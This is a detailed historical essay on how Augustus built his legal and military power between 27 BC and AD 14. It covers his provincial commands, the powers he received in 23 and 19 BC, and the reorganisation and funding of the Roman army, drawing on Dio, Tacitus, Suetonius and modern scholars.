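The position of the legions supports Dio only in part. Cassius Dio (1917) reports in *Roman History* that a few years later Marcus Primus, governor of Macedonia, was tried for making war on the Odrysae, a people of Thrace. Primus could not have fought that war without troops. The Senate's provinces also included Africa, which had a garrison against the peoples of the desert, and Illyricum, which bordered Italy. If Augustus had only wanted to disarm the Senate, he would not have left it an army so close to Rome. *The Augustan Settlement of 27 BC Summarized*, a teaching sheet from the University of Washington, describes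 the Senate's governors as usually having little or no military authority, which is true of Sicily or Asia but not of Macedonia.

Dio's description became more accurate over time. In 22 BC Augustus gave Cyprus and Narbonensis to the people on the grounds that they no longer needed his armies, and he later took over Dalmatia. Almost every new conquest went to the emperor, and by Dio's day the emperor's provinces were the ones with more than one legion. Dio mentions no case of the Senate taking a province from Augustus against his wishes.

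### How one man governed a dozen provinces

The legal form of Octavian's power mattered because it determined whose orders a general had to obey and who could dismiss him. Lacey (1974) thought that interest in Octavian's legal right to rule had declined, perhaps rightly, "in an age in which there is a score of Octavians in the world". He observed that such men govern because they won a civil war, and that their subjects tolerate them because they stopped it. That is a fair account of why Romans put up with Octavian.

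Octavian acquired no new office in 27 BC. He was already consul and intended to remain so, and he now had a province that stretched from Portugal to the Nile. Győri describes him as a proconsul outside Rome. Other historians hold that a consul's own imperium was enough, since consuls had always been able to lead armies abroad.

Augustus could not be in Spain and Syria at once, so he governed through legates, deputies who used his imperium in his name. Cassius Dio (*Roman History* 53.13) describes how they differed from the governors of the provinces left to the Senate.

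| | Senate and people's provinces | Octavian's provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Proconsul | Legate with the rank of propraetor |
| Who chose the governor | The lot, among qualified senators | Octavian |
| Length of service | One year | As long as Octavian pleased |
| Dress | Civilian, without a sword | Military uniform and sword |

The governors' titles were a misleading guide to their importance. A former praetor who drew Sicily was called a proconsul, while a former consul who commanded the legions in Syria was only a propraetor and had fewer attendants. Most senators cared about rank and could find the arrangement flattering. However, a proconsul held imperium of his own, while a legate's authority came from Octavian, so a legate who disobeyed him was exceeding his instructions.

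Dio probably makes the system sound tidier than it was in its first year. For example, he says that governors of both kinds put on the marks of office by fixed rules, with proconsuls in civilian dress, but Macedonia's proconsul can hardly have led an army into Thrace dressed that way.

Among Octavian's provinces, Egypt was an exception because he put a knight in charge instead of a senator. Senators could not easily go there or anywhere else to build up a following, because in 29 BC he had forbidden them to leave Italy without his permission. Dio mentions exceptions for Sicily and Narbonensis, which were close and peaceful and had no armed populations.

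Octavian also appointed procurators in both his own provinces and the people's. These agents collected revenue and spent it as instructed, although proconsuls still levied the tribute in the people's provinces. He nominally kept public funds separate from his own, but Dio says that he spent both as he saw fit. Dio attributes Octavian's absolute control to this and to his command of the soldiers.

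At the end of chapter 34 of the *Res Gestae*, Augustus writes that after the transfer he surpassed everyone in influence but had no more power than his colleagues in each magistracy. This was correct for the consulship, since his colleague Agrippa had the same formal powers. But Augustus had no colleague as governor of his provinces, so the comparison leaves out the legions he commanded there.

### Pompey's and Caesar's commands as precedents

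Octavian had precedents for his large provincial command. In 67 BC a law had given Pompey three years to clear the whole Mediterranean of pirates, with legates he chose himself. In 59 BC another law gave Caesar Cisalpine Gaul and Illyricum for five years, and the Senate added Transalpine Gaul. A law of 55 BC extended his command by five years.

The closest model for the grant of 27 BC is a law that the tribune Trebonius carried in 55 BC for the consuls Pompey and Crassus. According to Cassius Dio (*Roman History* 39.33), it gave one man Syria and the other the two Spains for five years, with as many soldiers as they wished and the right to make war and peace with anyone they pleased. Crassus went to Syria and died in 53 BC while invading the Parthian empire. Pompey stayed near Rome and governed Spain through legates, and he still held it when he became consul again in 52 BC. Romans had therefore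 already seen a consul in Italy control armies overseas through deputies.

Győri compares the grant of 27 BC with the extraordinary commands of the late Republic, but its scale was new. In the 50s Pompey, Crassus and Caesar each had an army, and each had to take the others into account. Octavian received the Spanish, Gallic and Syrian commands together, along with Egypt, and the governors of Macedonia and Africa could not rival him. He also received ten years in a single vote, whereas Caesar had needed two votes to get ten years.

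The grant of 27 BC also met less resistance than Trebonius's bill. Dio notes that many people took offence at the bill, and its supporters had to use violence to get it through the assembly. He mentions no speech against the grant, although he says that both the Senate and the people ratified it.

Unlike Pompey and Caesar, who had asked for provinces they did not yet have, Octavian gave up provinces he already held and received the most important ones back. In provinces such as Syria and Gaul, the vote changed the legal basis of his command but left him in charge. It made a practical difference in provinces such as Macedonia and Asia, where a senator he had not personally selected now went out to govern each year. The Senate could also say, for the first time in sixteen years, that it had decided who would command Rome's armies.

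### Five renewals

Octavian promised to pacify his provinces within ten years, and to return them sooner if he finished early. He never gave up the command itself, and Dio records five renewals of it.

| Year | Added term | Dio's remark |
|---|---|---|
| 18 BC | 5 years | Augustus said that five years would be enough |
| 13 BC | 5 years | The total came to ten after all |
| 8 BC | 10 years | He accepted "with a show of reluctance" |
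| AD 3 | 10 years | He accepted "ostensibly under compulsion" |
| AD 13 | 10 years | He accepted "with seeming reluctance" |

Augustus was seventy-four when he accepted the last renewal, and he died the following year with more than eight years of the term left.

For a term to limit a ruler, his authority must end on the set date unless someone else acts to extend it, and that other party must be able to refuse. Caesar's command met both conditions. When the Senate refused to let him keep it on the conditions he wanted, at the start of 49 BC, he had to choose between obedience and war. The Senate could refuse because Pompey had an army and was willing to use it. In 18 BC the Senate had no comparable commander to call on. Augustus had also gone on giving orders after the triumvirate expired, in 32 BC on the usual dating, which showed what he might do if another term ran out.

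The renewals are therefore good evidence of formal authority but almost no evidence of effective control. According to Suetonius, Augustus thought that he would be in danger as a private citizen and that it would be rash to entrust the state to several men, so he would not have welcomed a refusal in any case.

The time limit was still useful to Augustus. It let him present his command as temporary, and the return of Cyprus and Narbonensis in 22 BC gave the claim some substance. In 18 BC he also used it to define the position of Agrippa, his chief helper, granting him powers almost equal to his own for the same five years. By having the command renewed, Augustus acknowledged each time that it had been granted to him. After 32 BC he did not again rely on an office whose term had expired without a vote to renew it.

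Later emperors received their powers for life at the start of their reigns, but still held a festival every ten years as if renewing them. Dio says the custom continued in his own time, more than two hundred years after an emperor had last needed a vote to renew his powers.

Dio also reports that in 23 BC the Senate made Augustus proconsul for life, with no need to renew the power (*Roman History* 53.32), which seems to make the later renewals unnecessary. The two accounts agree if the vote of 23 BC concerned his imperium, while the five- and ten-year votes concerned the provinces in which he used it. He needed imperium on those terms because that year he gave up the consulship, on which his position had rested since 31 BC.

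## Giving up the consulship, 23 to 19 BC

In the summer of 23 BC Augustus resigned as consul on the Alban Mount, a hill south-east of Rome. He had held the office without a break since 31 BC, and eleven times in all according to CSUN's teaching sheet *The Constitutional Settlements*. The republican record was seven consulships, which the general Marius reached in 86 BC.

### Why the arrangement of 27 BC came under strain

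Until Augustus resigned the consulship in 23 BC, he was always one of Rome's two consuls. Most of his colleagues held the other consulship for the full year, so ambitious senators usually competed for a single place. He appointed ten praetors in 23 BC, and at that rate only about one praetor in ten could become consul. According to Dio, Augustus resigned so that as many men as possible could become consul, and he did so outside the city so that nobody could stop him.

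An illness earlier in the year had exposed a different weakness. Expecting to die, Augustus called together the magistrates and leading senators and knights. According to Dio, he named no successor. He gave his fellow consul Piso a book listing the armed forces and public revenues, and he gave his ring to Agrippa. The freedman doctor Antonius Musa then cured him with cold baths and cold drinks.

Legally, Augustus had nothing to leave to an heir. His consulship would end with his death, and the Senate could give his provinces to someone else. Handing the book to Piso was consistent with this, but everyone had expected him to prefer his young nephew Marcellus. *Documenti vecchi e nuovi su Ottaviano Augusto* quotes Velleius, who writes that people thought Marcellus would succeed to Augustus's *potentia*, his personal power, but could not hold it safely because of Agrippa. They expected a struggle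 over a position that no law had created. Augustus recovered, learned that Marcellus was on bad terms with Agrippa, and sent Agrippa to the East. Marcellus fell ill soon afterwards and died, although Musa gave him the same treatment as Augustus.

The trial of Marcus Primus did more open damage. As proconsul of Macedonia, Primus had made war on the Odrysae sometime between 25 and 23 BC. According to *Primus and Gabinius*, an article on the case, prosecutors charged him on his return with *maiestas*, roughly treason, because the Odrysae were friendly to Rome. In Cassius Dio's account, Primus claimed at one point that Augustus had approved the war and at another that Marcellus had.

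Either claim was embarrassing. If Augustus had told a proconsul to start a war, the Senate controlled its provinces only in name. If Marcellus had done so, a young man who had held no office higher than aedile was directing generals, and he could have had that influence only as the ruler's likely heir.

Augustus came to the court without a summons. The presiding praetor asked whether he had told Primus to make war, and he said no. Primus's advocate, Licinius Murena, demanded to know what he was doing there and who had called him, and Augustus replied that the public interest had.

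*Primus and Gabinius* points out that any order to Primus must have been oral, because he would have produced a written one. The jurors therefore had his word against that of Augustus. They convicted Primus, but a good number voted to acquit him even after Augustus denied his story.

### The conspiracy of Caepio and Murena

Cassius Dio goes straight from the trial to a plot against Augustus led by Fannius Caepio. Murena was named as an accomplice, though Dio did not know whether this was true or slander. The court convicted both men in their absence, and they were killed soon afterwards. Murena was well connected. Maecenas had married his sister Terentia, and Augustus thought highly of his brother Proculeius, but neither Maecenas nor Proculeius could save him.

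Some jurors had voted to acquit even these defendants. Augustus responded with a law that, when a defendant was absent, jurors must vote openly and must be unanimous to convict. A single juror could therefore prevent a conviction, but only by publicly voting to acquit.

Caepio had fled with two slaves, one of whom tried to defend him while the other deserted. Caepio's father freed the loyal slave, led the deserter through the Forum with a placard explaining his offence, and crucified him. Augustus took no action against the father. *Conspiracy of Caepio and Murena*, a commentary on a teaching website, takes the father's act as a claim that his son was innocent, and asks whether the whole affair was a purge. It notes that the chief informer, Castricius, later received Augustus's personal help in a court case, and that Maecenas warned Terentia, which he would hardly have done if he believed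 that her brother meant to murder his friend Augustus. These suspicions are reasonable, but no ancient author says that Augustus invented the plot.

The date of the plot is harder to settle, and it affects how we understand Augustus's resignation. Dio puts the trial and the plot in 22 BC, after Augustus had given up the consulship. The argument for 23 BC starts from the Capitoline Fasti, an official list of consuls cut in stone. For that year it names an Aulus Terentius Varro Murena, who either never took office or lost it, whereas every other source names Piso as Augustus's colleague. If this Murena was the conspirator, the plot came before the resignation.

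If the plot came before the resignation, the resignation would be a retreat. A man at the top of the state had turned against Augustus, who then gave up the office that offended his peers and kept what power he could. On Dio's dating, Augustus resigned before any known plot, and Murena and Caepio were angry about the new arrangement. Koehn (2010), in *Pompeius, Cassius und Augustus. Bemerkungen zum imperium maius*, an article on the powers of 23 BC, follows Dio and concludes that nobody can prove that opposition forced Augustus to resign. The web page *Crisis of the Regime* treats the resignation as his answer to the troubles of 23 and 22. But it places the discovery of the plot in late 23 or in 22, and CSUN dates the resignation to June or July of 23, so on those dates the plot cannot have caused the resignation.

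Dio's date is the safer one. He and Velleius call the conspirator Licinius or Lucius, while the stone has an A for Aulus, and no source describes the conspirator as a consul. Murena's question about who had summoned Augustus is also more pointed if Augustus no longer held a magistracy. Dio adds that Augustus's conduct at the trial earned him the right to convene the Senate as often as he liked, which a sitting consul already had. But Dio is loose with dates in these years, and the tribunician power Augustus received in 23 should also have let him convene the Senate, so the reward is slightly odd on either dating.

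### What he laid down and what he received

When Augustus resigned the consulship, he gave up its ordinary powers in Rome, such as presiding over the Senate and elections, and the twelve attendants with rods who walked ahead of a consul. He kept his provinces and their legions because the ten-year grant of 27 BC had not yet expired. He also chose his own replacement, which no republican consul had been entitled to do. His choice was a generous one, Lucius Sestius, who had fought for Caesar's killer Brutus and still kept portraits of him. Dio thought that Augustus was honouring Sestius's loyalty.

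The Senate then voted Augustus several powers. The table compares Dio's list with the republican practice.

| What Dio reports | Who had it under the Republic | What was different for Augustus |
|---|---|---|
| The powers of a tribune | Ten plebeians, elected for one year | He held them for life, without being a tribune |
| The right to raise one matter at any meeting of the Senate | Magistrates in office | He needed no office |
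| The power of a proconsul | A governor, who lost it on entering Rome | It did not lapse when he entered the city |
| Authority above that of other governors | Rarely anyone, and only for a particular war | It covered all subject territory and had no particular war as its purpose |

The tribunician power was Augustus's main legal instrument inside Rome. It gave him all the powers and privileges of a tribune, including the veto and the religious protection of his person. Cassius Dio (*Roman History* 53.17) says it also let emperors destroy, without trial, anyone who wronged them even by word. He was writing after two centuries of emperors, so this is poor evidence for what the Senate voted in 23 BC.

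Augustus could not lawfully be a tribune, because the office was open only to plebeians and his adoption by Caesar had made him a patrician. This worked to his advantage, because by taking a tribune's powers without the office he avoided the yearly election and the nine colleagues who could have obstructed him.

There was an awkward precedent in Julius Caesar, who, according to Cassius Dio (*Roman History* 42.20.3), took on the tribunes' authority "practically for life" and sat with them on their benches. Augustus also had some tribunician rights before 23 BC, since Tacitus, summarizing the years after the triumvirate, mentions a tribune's right to protect the plebs. The vote of 23 probably completed a set of rights he already held in part.

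Emperors also counted the years of their reigns by their tribunician power. Dio says that in theory they received it each year, along with the elected tribunes. Formally, Augustus therefore held the power for life and renewed it each year.

Augustus later shared the tribunician power. In the *Res Gestae* he says that he asked the Senate five times for a colleague in it. Agrippa was the first, and the Senate gave him a five-year term, which it later extended by another five. Both terms appear in a fragment of Augustus's funeral speech for Agrippa, which the historian Sawiński prints in Latin. Elected tribunes could not choose their colleagues, but Augustus had only colleagues he had asked for, and their power expired while his did not.

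The proconsular power mattered mostly outside Rome. An ordinary proconsul lost his imperium when he crossed the *pomerium*, the sacred boundary of the city, which is why Pompey had stayed outside it during his Spanish command. Augustus kept his, so he could live in Rome, command armies on the Rhine or in Syria, and travel to them and back without another vote. Under the Republic a man was either a civilian magistrate in the city or a commander in a province, but Augustus could now be both at once.

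### Did he outrank the other governors?

Historians have argued most about the last item on Dio's list, which they call greater imperium (*imperium maius*). Unless Augustus had this power, a proconsul of Macedonia or Africa could lawfully refuse his orders, though refusing would have been unwise.

In the nineteenth century Theodor Mommsen, relying on Dio, argued that the Principate had two legal foundations, greater imperium and the tribunician power. The historian Jochen Bleicken objected that the Romans ranked offices, with consuls above praetors, but did not rank men who held the same office. He argued that a law putting one proconsul above the others would have openly created a monarchy and made Augustus's elaborate arrangements pointless.

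Koehn answers that equality between colleagues applied to politics in the city, and that Romans set it aside in war. When two consuls led one army, they commanded on alternate days, and the one off duty had no veto. In 43 BC Cicero proposed that Cassius, one of Caesar's killers, should have greater imperium than the governor of any province he entered in his war against Dolabella, a consul who sided with Antony. The Senate refused at first, but Cassius eventually received the power. Augustus therefore had a precedent from opponents of one-man rule. Bleicken later accepted that Augustus received such a privilege in 23 BC, to replace the superiority over governors he had enjoyed as consul.

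But Cassius's power was for one war only, and it applied only in a province where he was present. The French historian Jean-Louis Ferrary suggests that if Augustus received greater imperium at all in 23 BC, it was for his planned journey to the East and applied only in the provinces he visited. Koehn objects that Augustus did not leave until the following year, and that Dio mentions no such restriction.

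Koehn also offers a new reading of Dio's Greek. Dio writes that Augustus was to hold the proconsular power "permanently and once for all", which English translators have taken to mean for life. Koehn thinks "permanently" means that the power did not lapse at the city boundary, and "once for all" means that it was superior throughout subject territory. If he is right, the vote set no length of time, which is another way to reconcile it with the later renewals of the provincial command.

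Documents from the period might be expected to settle the matter, but each is weaker evidence than it first appears.

The funeral speech for Agrippa, who died in 12 BC, survives in Greek on a papyrus published in 1970. In it Augustus tells the dead man that no one's imperium was greater than his in any province to which the state sent him. Some historians conclude that Agrippa was only equal to the local governors, and that Augustus, as Agrippa's equal, did not outrank them either. But "no one's was greater than yours" can also mean "yours was the greatest". Koehn thinks the sentence allows both readings, and he is right that it cannot refute Dio.

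The edict of Paemeiobriga records two decisions that Augustus made on 14 and 15 February 15 BC. It survives on a small bronze tablet found in 1999 near Bembibre in north-western Spain, according to the Epigraphic Database Heidelberg. In the translation in EAGLE's *HEpOl 16498*, Augustus confirms one hillfort community's immunity from public burdens and orders the people of another to share their neighbours' duties. The heading gives him the title of proconsul, which he never mentions in the *Res Gestae*. The heading supports Dio's remark that emperors used the title whenever they were outside the city boundary.

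Augustus issued these orders at Narbo, in a province he had returned to the people in 22 BC. He could evidently act as proconsul while in another governor's territory. But the orders concerned Spain, his own province, so they do not show him overruling anybody.

The Cyrene edicts are the best evidence that Augustus gave orders in a province he did not govern. *Cyrene Edicts of Augustus*, a catalogue entry, describes the marble slab that bears them, from the public square of Cyrene in modern Libya. In 7–6 BC Augustus set new rules for choosing juries there and required Roman citizens without an exemption to pay for local public duties. Cyrene belonged to one of the people's provinces, and Augustus was not there at the time. Last (1947), in *Imperivm Maivs*, recalls that many scholars took the edicts, published in the 1920s, as final proof of Dio's statement, though he himself thought the debate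 had left some points obscure. The edicts prove that Augustus gave orders to Cyrene, but they do not state which of his powers entitled him to do so.

The first official text to mention greater imperium is a Senate decree of AD 20, six years after Augustus died. It concerns Gnaeus Piso, a son of Augustus's fellow consul in 23 BC, whom prosecutors had accused of murdering Tiberius's adopted son Germanicus. The decree recalls that Germanicus's eastern command of AD 17 gave him greater imperium than the proconsul of any province he entered, while Tiberius's imperium was greater than his in every matter. This proves that the Romans explicitly ranked proconsular powers in three grades by AD 17, but not that they already did so in 23 BC, although Cooley, in *The Senatus Consultum de Cn. Pisone Patre*, notes that Tiberius took Augustus as the model for his administration.

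Augustus was giving orders in the people's provinces long before the Cyrene edicts. When he visited Asia and Bithynia in 20 BC on his eastern journey, he made reforms, gave money to some communities, and demanded more than the normal tribute from others, according to Cassius Dio. He also reduced the people of Cyzicus to slavery because they had killed some Romans in a factional quarrel. Dio treats these actions as careful attention to provinces that were not formally under Augustus, and records no protest from a governor.

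Koehn's explanation for this continuity is persuasive. As consul, Augustus could send instructions to the people's governors, and in 27 BC the Senate had let him issue written instructions to every official leaving for a province. Giving up the consulship would have ended this superior standing, but the vote of 23 BC restored it under another name. The governors would have noticed little difference. This also helps explain why the surviving evidence is so hard to interpret, since governors who always obeyed left no record of whether they were obliged to.

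### The dictatorship he refused

The common people of Rome were unhappy that Augustus was no longer consul. In 22 BC the Tiber flooded, disease spread through Italy and farmers stopped working the land. According to Cassius Dio, people believed these disasters had struck because Augustus was not consul that year. A crowd shut the senators in their meeting house and threatened to burn it down unless they voted to make him dictator. Then the people took twenty-four rods, the number that belonged to a dictator, and begged him to accept the office and take charge of the grain supply.

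Augustus took on the grain supply, as Pompey had once done, and arranged for two former praetors to supervise the distribution each year. He refused the dictatorship, and tore his clothes when arguments and pleas failed to calm the crowd. He also refused to be censor for life, and appointed two other men as censors, the officials who supervised the list of senators and public morals. But Dio says that Augustus did much of their work himself.

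Dio explains that Augustus already had more power and honour than any dictator, and was right to avoid the jealousy and hatred that the title would arouse. The first claim is true if power means the ability to get things done. A traditional dictator soon had to resign and depended on an army that the state had raised for him. Dio did not need special insight into Augustus's mind to make the second claim, since senators had killed Caesar within weeks of his becoming dictator for life.

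Augustus mentions the refusal in the *Res Gestae* and adds that he turned down an offer to be consul every year for life. He was plainly proud of both refusals, and a reader of the inscription would have concluded that he declined power.

Augustus's conduct after the refusal is a better guide to his power. He left for Sicily and the East that year and stayed away for about three years, holding no magistracy in Rome. When two rivals for a vacant consulship came to him in Sicily, he rebuked them and ordered the vote to take place while both were absent. He sent Agrippa to govern the city. In 19 BC, after deadly riots over another election, he named a consul himself, Quintus Lucretius, whom the triumvirs had once put on their death lists. Unlike a republican consul, who became a private citizen when his year ended, Augustus could choose consuls from abroad because people obeyed him whether or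 not he was consul.

Augustus still needed formal authority. He had secured the tribunician and proconsular powers before he refused the dictatorship, and without them a veto or an order to a governor would have been openly illegal. He could turn down titles because he already held powers that served the same purpose under less offensive names. The refusal also shows a limit on his power. He could have taken the dictatorship by popular demand and with a vote of the Senate behind him, but he judged that the resentment would outweigh the benefit of the title.

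### The consul's rods, 19 BC

In 22 BC the crowd had offered Augustus visible signs of command, which a tribune lacked. He had more power than any consul, but in the city he had no right to a consul's rods or official chair.

Augustus came home in 19 BC, entering Rome at night to avoid the official welcome. Cassius Dio reports that he then accepted election to supervise morals for five years, to hold a censor's authority for the same period, and to hold a consul's authority for life. From then on he could have twelve rods carried before him everywhere and sit between the two consuls of the year. The Romans also offered to swear to obey whatever laws he proposed. He declined the oath because, in Dio's view, he knew people would keep the laws they agreed with and ignore the others, whatever they swore.

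Part of this account conflicts with Augustus's own. In the *Res Gestae* he says that the Senate and people wanted to make him sole guardian of laws and morals with supreme power, but that he refused any office that went against ancestral custom and did what the Senate wanted through his tribunician power. He may have refused an office that Dio thought he accepted, or he may have taken on the work without the title, as he had done with the censorship in 22.

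Historians also disagree about whether Augustus received a consul's power or only the outward signs of it. Dio mentions a consul's authority, but the only results he describes are the rods and the chair. In the *Res Gestae*, however, Augustus says that he completed a census alone with consular imperium in 8 BC, when he was not consul. The Senate might have granted him that power just for the census, but a standing power from 19 BC is the simpler explanation.

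The signs mattered in themselves, because most Romans judged who was in charge by what they could see. In 32 BC Octavian had needed armed men around him to sit with the consuls, but by 19 BC he had a legal right to sit between them. He held the consulship only twice more, in 5 and 2 BC, and according to CSUN he did so to preside over his adopted sons' entry into public life.

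## Command and pay of the legions, 30 BC to AD 9

The powers Augustus received between 27 and 19 BC gave him a legal right to command. But they did not stop anyone else from doing what he had done in 44 BC, when he held no office and recruited thousands of Caesar's veterans with money and promises. A rival would have needed enough money to pay soldiers and a reputation that attracted them. Over the following decades Augustus made both very hard to acquire.

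### From about sixty legions to twenty-eight

After Cleopatra's death Octavian had far more soldiers than he could use. By modern estimates, he and Antony together had about sixty legions, many of them under strength. According to *Pay and Superannuation in the Roman Army* (1950), Antony had thirty, though perhaps only 50,000 of his men were Roman citizens. Octavian soon cut the total to fewer than thirty. Rome had 28 legions in AD 9, when German tribes destroyed three under the general Quinctilius Varus. Augustus did not replace them, and Tacitus counts 25 legions in AD 23.

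In the *Res Gestae* (English translation on Livius), Augustus says that about 500,000 citizens swore the soldier's oath to him during his career. He settled more than 300,000 of them in colonies or sent them home after their service, and gave them all land or money. Twenty-eight of the colonies were in Italy, and others were as far apart as Spain and Syria.

Augustus boasts that he was the first and only founder of veteran colonies to pay for the land. He says he spent about 600 million sesterces in Italy and 260 million in the provinces on settlements in 30 and 14 BC. The claim is fair if he means that earlier commanders took what they needed. But some of the land came from Italian communities that he evicted after Actium for backing Antony. Cassius Dio reports that he offered most of these people new homes overseas, in places such as Philippi, and gave or promised money to the rest.

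Money from Egypt paid many of these costs. Cassius Dio writes that Octavian's officials took money from everyone accused of an offence and demanded two-thirds of the property of everyone else. Octavian cleared his debts to the troops and gave the soldiers with him a further thousand sesterces each for not plundering Alexandria. So much money reached Rome in 29 BC that prices rose and interest on loans fell from 12 per cent to 4.

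Augustus kept most of the remaining legions on or near the frontiers, in Spain, on the Rhine, in the Balkans, in Syria and in Egypt. Macedonia, one of the Senate's provinces with an army, had lost its legions by about 10 BC, when the frontier moved north, according to the historian Devereaux's essay *The Afterlife of the Roman Republic*. When Augustus died, the proconsul of Africa was the only governor in the Senate's provinces who still commanded a legion.

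No legion was based in Italy, where the main force was the Praetorian Guard, nine cohorts that protected the ruler. Republican generals had kept bodyguards on campaign, but a permanent guard in Italy was new. Suetonius says Augustus never allowed more than three cohorts in Rome, where they had no camp, and sent the others to nearby towns. This made the soldiers less conspicuous but kept them within reach. In 2 BC he appointed two knights to command them, so no senator controlled the troops closest to the Senate house. The danger such a guard posed to the ruling family became clear in AD 41, when it chose an emperor.

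### Fixed terms of service

Soldiers of the late Republic had no fixed date of discharge and relied on their generals for land, which the Senate repeatedly resisted granting. Octavian had used this grievance, and the mutinies after Actium showed that it could also threaten him.

In 13 BC Augustus set standard terms of service for soldiers. In Cassius Dio's account, Praetorians were to serve for twelve years and other soldiers for sixteen, and at discharge they would receive a fixed sum of money instead of the land they were always demanding. Augustus wanted to leave them no excuse for revolt. Dio adds that the soldiers were neither pleased nor angry, while civilians began to hope that nobody would take their farms again.

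In AD 5, soldiers complained about poor rewards and refused to serve beyond their agreed time. The Senate voted 20,000 sesterces to a Praetorian who had completed sixteen years and 12,000 to a legionary who had completed twenty. The legionary's sum was more than thirteen years of ordinary pay, but he now had to serve four years longer than before to receive it.

Suetonius writes that Augustus bound all soldiers everywhere to one scale of pay and rewards, according to their rank. Speidel, defending his own reconstruction of army pay in *Roman army pay scales revisited*, treats this passage as the foundation for any modern estimate. The uniform scale mattered politically because a general could no longer improve his men's terms on his own initiative. A legate on the Rhine paid his soldiers the same as a legate in Syria, in coins bearing Augustus's head, and could not promise them farms.

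Soldiers depended on Augustus to discharge them on time, and he did not always do so. Soon after his death in AD 14, legions on the Rhine and in the Balkans mutinied. Tacitus writes of men who had served for thirty or forty years.

### Egypt and the rule against senators

The knights who governed Egypt for Octavian held the title of prefect. The first was Cornelius Gallus, an officer and well-known love poet, who had taken over Antony's army in North Africa and then beaten off Antony's attempt to win it back.

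Cassius Dio explains that Octavian did not dare entrust Egypt to a senator because of its large population, grain and wealth. He even forbade senators to live there unless he gave them permission by name. Tacitus writes in his *Annals* that whoever held Egypt could starve Italy and defend the province against large armies with a small garrison. He counts the ban among the secrets of Augustus's rule and says it also covered the leading knights. In AD 19 Tiberius severely rebuked even his adopted son Germanicus for visiting Alexandria without permission.

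A knight had never held a magistracy that carried imperium, so he would normally have had no right to command legions. Octavian therefore gave the prefect of Egypt, who was a knight, powers like those of a Roman magistrate. The prefect commanded an army, but he had no republican career behind him and no seat in the Senate, where he might have found support against Augustus.

Formally, Egypt belonged to Rome like any other conquest. Augustus writes in the *Res Gestae* that he added it "to the empire of the Roman people", and Velleius says that its taxes went into the state treasury. But only Augustus's appointees could collect those taxes, and the Senate could not send a member to see how they did it.

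### What Augustus paid from his own funds

The table adds up the payments in the *Res Gestae* that concern soldiers and the two public treasuries.

| What Augustus paid for | When | Million sesterces |
|---|---|---|
| Land for veterans in Italy | 30 and 14 BC | about 600 |
| Land for veterans in the provinces | 30 and 14 BC | about 260 |
| Cash for discharged soldiers | Five years between 7 and 2 BC | 400 |
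| The state treasury, in four payments | Undated | 150 |
| The new military treasury | AD 6 | 170 |
| **Total** | | **about 1,580** |

His cash gifts to the people of Rome and to settled veterans come to at least another 620 million, using the numbers of recipients he gives, bringing the total to about 2,200 million. An appendix to the inscription, written by someone else, puts his gifts to the treasury, the city's plebs and discharged soldiers at 600 million denarii, or 2,400 million sesterces. The figures agree reasonably well, but they all come from Augustus's side, and no independent accounts survive to check them.

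Augustus calls some of this money his *patrimonium*, or inherited estate. Much of it came from civil war, confiscation and the spoils of Egypt. Legacies were another large source. Cassius Dio mentions that Agrippa left Augustus most of his property, and that Vedius Pollio, a rich knight, left him a good share of his own. According to Suetonius, Augustus wrote in his will that he had received 1,400 million sesterces from friends' wills over the previous twenty years and had spent nearly all of it on the state.

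These gifts gave Augustus influence that no office could provide. The Senate's finances fell short four times, and each time he made up the difference with a payment to the state treasury. When earthquakes struck the province of Asia, he paid its tribute for the year himself. Asia belonged to the Senate and people, so he was both relieving their subjects and covering their lost income.

### The military treasury and the taxes

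Augustus could not keep paying the rewards voted in AD 5. According to Dio, he asked the Senate for a permanent source of revenue that would support the soldiers without hardship to anyone, but nobody could find a tax that suited everyone. In AD 6 he founded the military treasury (*aerarium militare*) in his own name and that of Tiberius, his adopted son and likely successor. He gave it 170 million sesterces and promised more every year. Some kings and cities also contributed. Three former praetors, chosen by lot, administered it for three years at a time. Augustus dates the foundation to the consulship of Lepidus and Arruntius (AD 6), though Gardner, a historian of Roman family law, puts it in AD 5.

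Augustus then told each senator to look for revenue independently and send him written proposals. Dio says Augustus already had a plan and thought this was the surest way to make them accept it. He rejected every proposal and introduced a 5 per cent tax on inheritances, saying he had found it in Julius Caesar's papers. Very near relatives and very poor people were exempt. Gardner points out that almost nothing is known about how far the exemptions went, so nobody can estimate the yield confidently.

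The other source was a sales tax. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare describes it as a 1 per cent tax on auctions in Rome, introduced in AD 6. Tacitus confirms the rate and reports that Tiberius later refused to abolish the tax because the military treasury depended on it. But Tacitus says only that it was introduced after the civil wars, so it may have been older than the treasury.

Roman citizens in Italy had paid no direct tax since 167 BC except emergency levies, such as those before Actium. They regarded the exemption as a privilege of the people who had won the empire. The inheritance tax also came in a year of famine and fires, when the peoples of Dalmatia and Pannonia, in the western Balkans, were in revolt. Dio writes that the common people openly discussed revolution and that someone posted pamphlets at night. The Senate offered rewards for information about who wrote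 them.

Senators disliked the 5 per cent inheritance tax because they owned the largest estates and left money to friends as a matter of honour. In AD 13, seven years after it began, they were still trying to get rid of it. According to Dio (*Roman History* 56.28), Augustus again invited written suggestions, but told his grandsons Germanicus and Drusus not to express a view. He feared that the senators would take any opinion of theirs for his own and adopt it without further inquiry. When he saw that the senators would accept any tax except the existing one, he announced a levy on land and houses without saying how high it would be, and immediately sent men out to list everyone's property. The senators then decided to accept the inheritance tax.

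This case is useful because the senators and Augustus clearly wanted different things. The senators could complain for years and propose alternatives without coming to harm, and Augustus felt he had to outmanoeuvre them rather than simply order them to pay. But he could start assessing their land before anyone had voted on a land tax, and they had no comparable threat to use against him.

### What 28 legions cost in a year

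An estimate of army pay shows how far Augustus's gifts went. Ancient writers give a legionary's pay as 900 sesterces a year, in three instalments. The size of a legion is less certain. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give about 4,800 legionaries, while *Pay and Superannuation in the Roman Army* assumes an average of 5,000 for a later period. At 5,000 men, the sum is

28 legions × 5,000 men × 900 sesterces = 126 million sesterces a year.

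At 4,800 men the answer is 121 million, and at 5,500, a common figure for a legion at full strength, it is 139 million.

The army also included auxiliaries, soldiers recruited mostly from non-citizens in the provinces. Dio could not find out how many there were, but Tacitus thought that in AD 23 they roughly equalled the legions. Historians have long disputed their pay, and estimates for the infantry range from a third of a legionary's pay to the same amount. Speidel argues for five-sixths, relying partly on a receipt of AD 38 for one auxiliary horseman's pay from Vindonissa, in modern Switzerland. His critic Richard Alston thinks that such documents cannot give exact rates.

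| Troops | Men | Sesterces a year each | Million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legionaries | 140,000 | 900 | 126 |
| Auxiliaries | about 140,000 | 300 to 900 | 42 to 126 |
| Praetorians, if each cohort had 500 men | 4,500 | about 3,000 | 13.5 |
| **Total** | | | **about 180 to 265** |

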